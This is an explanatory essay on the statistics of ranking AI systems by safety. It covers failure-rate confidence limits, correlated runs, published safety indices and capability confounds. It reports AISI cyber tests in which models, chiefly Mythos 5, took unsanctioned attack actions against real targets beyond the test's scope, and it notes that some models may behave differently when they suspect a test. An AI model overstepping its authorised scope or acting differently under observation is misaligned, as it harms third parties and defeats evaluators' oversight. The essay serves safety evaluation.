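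A high upper limit on a system's failure rate means that the system has had little testing, not that it is dangerous. The chance that A is safer than B depends on the prior. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the chance is 18%. With a prior that expects a 1% failure rate and counts as much as 100 earlier runs, it is 49%. The two systems should be ranked as tied until A has had more runs. A buyer who has to choose today should prefer B, because its highest plausible failure rate is much lower.

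### Runs that share a cause

These limits assume that the runs are independent. If A's 20 runs were really four scenarios with five repeats each, they provide less information, as with several mathematics problems from one template. Suppose half of the variation in results comes from the scenario. The 20 runs then count as

$$\frac{20}{1 + (5-1) \times 0.5} \approx 6.7$$

and A's upper limit rises from 14% to 36%. For a system that always responds to the same prompt in the same way, 200 repeats count as one run.

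Failures can also share a cause. A mistake in the test's instructions might cause failures in ten runs, and those failures are weak evidence of how the system behaves with correct instructions. Failures within one run are even more closely related.

### The UK AISI runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found dangerous behavior during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, which went beyond the test's scope and targeted real people and organizations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting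 incident* (2026) confirms the number of Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

An analyst should count runs rather than actions here, since AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. Counting actions would make the evidence against Mythos 5 look much stronger than it is. If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally safe and every action was independent, Mythos 5 would take at least 17 of the 19 actions 0.16% of the time. If they were equally safe but only the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would produce at least nine of the ten bad runs 1.7% of the time.

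Even 1.7% is probably too low, because some runs used material that an earlier run had left online, so the runs weren't fully independent. If this and other shared causes halve the effective number of runs, the figure rises to roughly 7%. Some runs also had a faulty prompt, which led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. If Mythos 5 had more than its share of those runs, the comparison is biased against it. But the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, since some occurred in runs with the correct instructions.

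The data therefore moderately support ranking Mythos 5 as less safe than Sol on this test. They don't support any order between Sol and the other five models. Those six models had one bad run in 79, and if they were all equally safe, that run would have come from Sol 44% of the time. The data also don't support ranking the five against each other. If they had about nine runs each, the upper limit on each model's rate of bad runs is 28%, higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.

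AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access, so none of these rates applies to a product the public can use.

### A larger test of the same behavior

AISI then built a test with enough runs to compare models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models on the same 100 simulated scenarios, again with the classifiers off. The table gives the share of each model's runs in which it took an unsanctioned attack to its final stage. The upper limits are calculated from the rounded rates, assuming all runs are independent.

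| Model | Runs | Rate | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | 0.6% |

Mythos 5 is now clearly behind Sol. Opus 4.8 and Sol are too close to separate, and 153 of Opus 4.8's 200 runs were cut off at the limit on how much text the model could process, so its rate might have been higher in a longer test. The order among the four safest models is doubtful. If Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were equally safe, the roughly five failures between them would all come from Opus 5 about 9% of the time. The upper limits are somewhat too low because each scenario was repeated. In the worst case, Opus 5.5's 300 runs count as only 100, which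 raises its limit to 3%.

The two models with no failures may have had different reasons for stopping. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models in GPT-5.5's position could take unsanctioned actions more often where such actions are easier. Opus 5.5 was also the only model that never developed and tested an attack. If the tester had counted that earlier stage as a failure, the two models would not have tied.

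A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so its 32% may not show how it would behave in real use. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Their low rates could mean that Anthropic has made its models safer, that the models have become better at recognizing such tests, or both.

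In its own test, Anthropic restarted a transcript of the original incident from a particular point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Because every replay started from the same point, more replays would make the 83% estimate more precise but wouldn't show how often a model gets into that situation. Mythos 5's rate was 21%, 60% or 83% depending on the test, but it was the highest in all three.

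### Three published safety rankings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies, and Stanford University's HELM Safety scores language models. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chat systems. MLCommons describes the size of the test in *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* and explains the grades in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

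| | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | AILuminate v1.0 | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | Nine companies | General-purpose chat systems | Language models |
| Evidence | 37 indicators in six domains, up to 3 June 2026 | 12,000 private prompts in 12 hazard categories | Five existing benchmarks |
| Judged by | Seven experts | A group of AI models | Answer keys and AI models |
| Combined by | Averaging the experts' grades in each domain, then averaging the domains | Converting the share of unsafe responses into one of five grades | Averaging the five benchmark scores |

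Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) on the index's scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3. Meta followed with 1.32, Z.ai with 0.88, Alibaba Cloud with 0.87, xAI with 0.65, DeepSeek with 0.47 and Mistral with 0.33. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within a domain, and not every expert graded every domain. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the experts disagreed or estimate intervals for the companies' ranks.

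Small gaps in these scores mean little. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Assuming five experts graded each domain, OpenAI would have reached a C+ if two of them had each raised one of its grades by a single step.

The ranking also partly reflects how much companies disclose. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and those five took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the 37 indicators, and the survey gave the experts information they lacked about the other companies. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

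Anthropic ranks first in the index, although its Mythos 5 had the highest failure rate in AISI's tests. The two results are compatible because the index mostly grades a company's practices, and its evidence ends before the July runs. But a buyer can't infer from Anthropic's grade that a particular Claude model is safer than a rival's model.

AILuminate tests systems directly and bases most of its grades on how a system's share of unsafe responses compares with that of two reference systems that anyone can obtain. A grade of "Good" therefore means that a system is about as safe as those two, which may not be safe enough for a given use. The top grade, "Excellent", instead requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses be unsafe.

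Even 12,000 prompts are not many for a limit that strict. If they are spread evenly over the 12 hazard categories, each category has 1,000. If a system gives no unsafe responses in a category, the upper confidence limit on its unsafe response rate there is still 0.3%. MLCommons also lists noise from automatic grading as a limitation. If the grading models wrongly flag one safe response in 1,000, a perfect system would appear to have an unsafe response rate of 0.1%.

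MLCommons has also published a draft benchmark that measures how much a system's safety falls when someone tries to get past its safeguards. The size of the fall can mislead by itself. A system that goes from 99% safe responses to 90% has fallen further than one that goes from 92% to 86%, but it is still safer under attack. A ranking should include both how safe each system is under attack and how far its safety fell.

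HELM Safety's overall score is a plain average of five benchmarks, which doesn't show what kind of failure lowered it. One of the benchmarks, XSTest, includes harmless requests to check whether a model refuses too much. A model that gives a few dangerous answers can therefore get the same average as one that is only overcautious. Another benchmark, SimpleSafetyTests, has only 100 prompts, and a model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence). HELM Safety is also one of the indicators in the AI Safety Index, so agreement between the two about a company isn't independent confirmation.

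### Rivals testing each other's models

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the usual safeguards. Such comparable safety results for rival developers' models are rare.

Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic of both companies' models did not produce a single ranking. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but o3 and o4-mini better resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time and made few errors, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more errors, so which models rank higher depends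 on how the tester counts refusals. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Differences between models from the same company thus mattered as much as differences between the two companies.

A developer usually designs its tests around faults it has seen in its own models, and may then train the models to avoid those faults. Its tests could therefore be biased against its own models or in their favor. A ranking that holds in both companies' tests is more credible than a ranking found in only one company's tests.

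### Do safety scores measure capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the direction in which the models' results varied most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

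Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations with capability of 0.79 and 0.62. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. Others had low or negative correlations with it, including tests of sycophancy (a model's tendency to repeat a user's opinion back to them) and tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

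The evidence is weaker for ranking closely matched models. The models tested ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to some of the best open models of the time, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. With at most 26 models, the 95% interval for Chatbot Arena's correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, which includes values that Ren and colleagues treat as low (below 0.4). Many people also wouldn't call Chatbot Arena a safety test, because it measures users' preferences.

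A correlation with capability doesn't make a safety score wrong. More capable models may cause fewer accidents, as the paper says, and users benefit from that whatever the reason. The correlation matters more when crediting a developer for its work on safety. Suppose safety scores typically equal 50 plus half the capability score. Model A scores 60 on capability and 82 on safety, 2 points above the expected 80. Model B scores 40 on capability and 78 on safety, 8 points above the expected 70. A is the safer choice for a user, but B's developer has done more to improve safety beyond what capability would explain.

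The 2026 AISI results show that failure rates can rise or fall as capability grows. The rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues think that growing capability may partly explain this, because fewer practical obstacles stop a more capable model. Anthropic's later models had rates of 1% or less. If they did better partly because they recognized the test, their scores improved with capability for a reason unrelated to safety, and subtracting the expected effect of capability wouldn't reveal how they behave outside tests.

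### Ranks or thresholds

A ranking always has a first place, even if every system in it is dangerous. In the AI Safety Index, the best of the nine companies received a C+, and three received failing grades. Evaluators can instead set a maximum failure rate in advance and check whether the upper limit on each system's failure rate is below it. This doesn't require comparable results for rival systems, so it is useful when those are scarce, but it can require many runs.

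| Highest acceptable failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

The rule also often rejects systems whose true failure rate is below the maximum. If the maximum is 1% and the tester does 299 runs, a system with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. Doing more runs and allowing a small number of failures would let more of these systems pass.

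Developers can weaken thresholds that they set for themselves. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger levels. It recommends that several companies set thresholds that outsiders can measure.

A threshold also depends more than a ranking does on how realistic the test is. It is useful only if the measured rate is close to the rate in actual use, whereas a ranking can be right as long as the test affects all the systems similarly. For example, Mythos 5 came last in all three tests, but its rates ranged from 21% to 83%, so nobody could tell from them how often it would fail in ordinary work. All three tests concerned the same kind of behavior, so Mythos 5 might not come last on other risks.

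A regulator could use a threshold to decide whether a system may be released and a ranking to decide which system to examine first. For the ranking, it makes sense to sort systems by the upper limits on their failure rates, highest first. The system with no failures in 20 runs would then come before the one with a single failure in 200. The first system's developer could move it down the list by paying for more runs, provided that the regulator chooses the tests.
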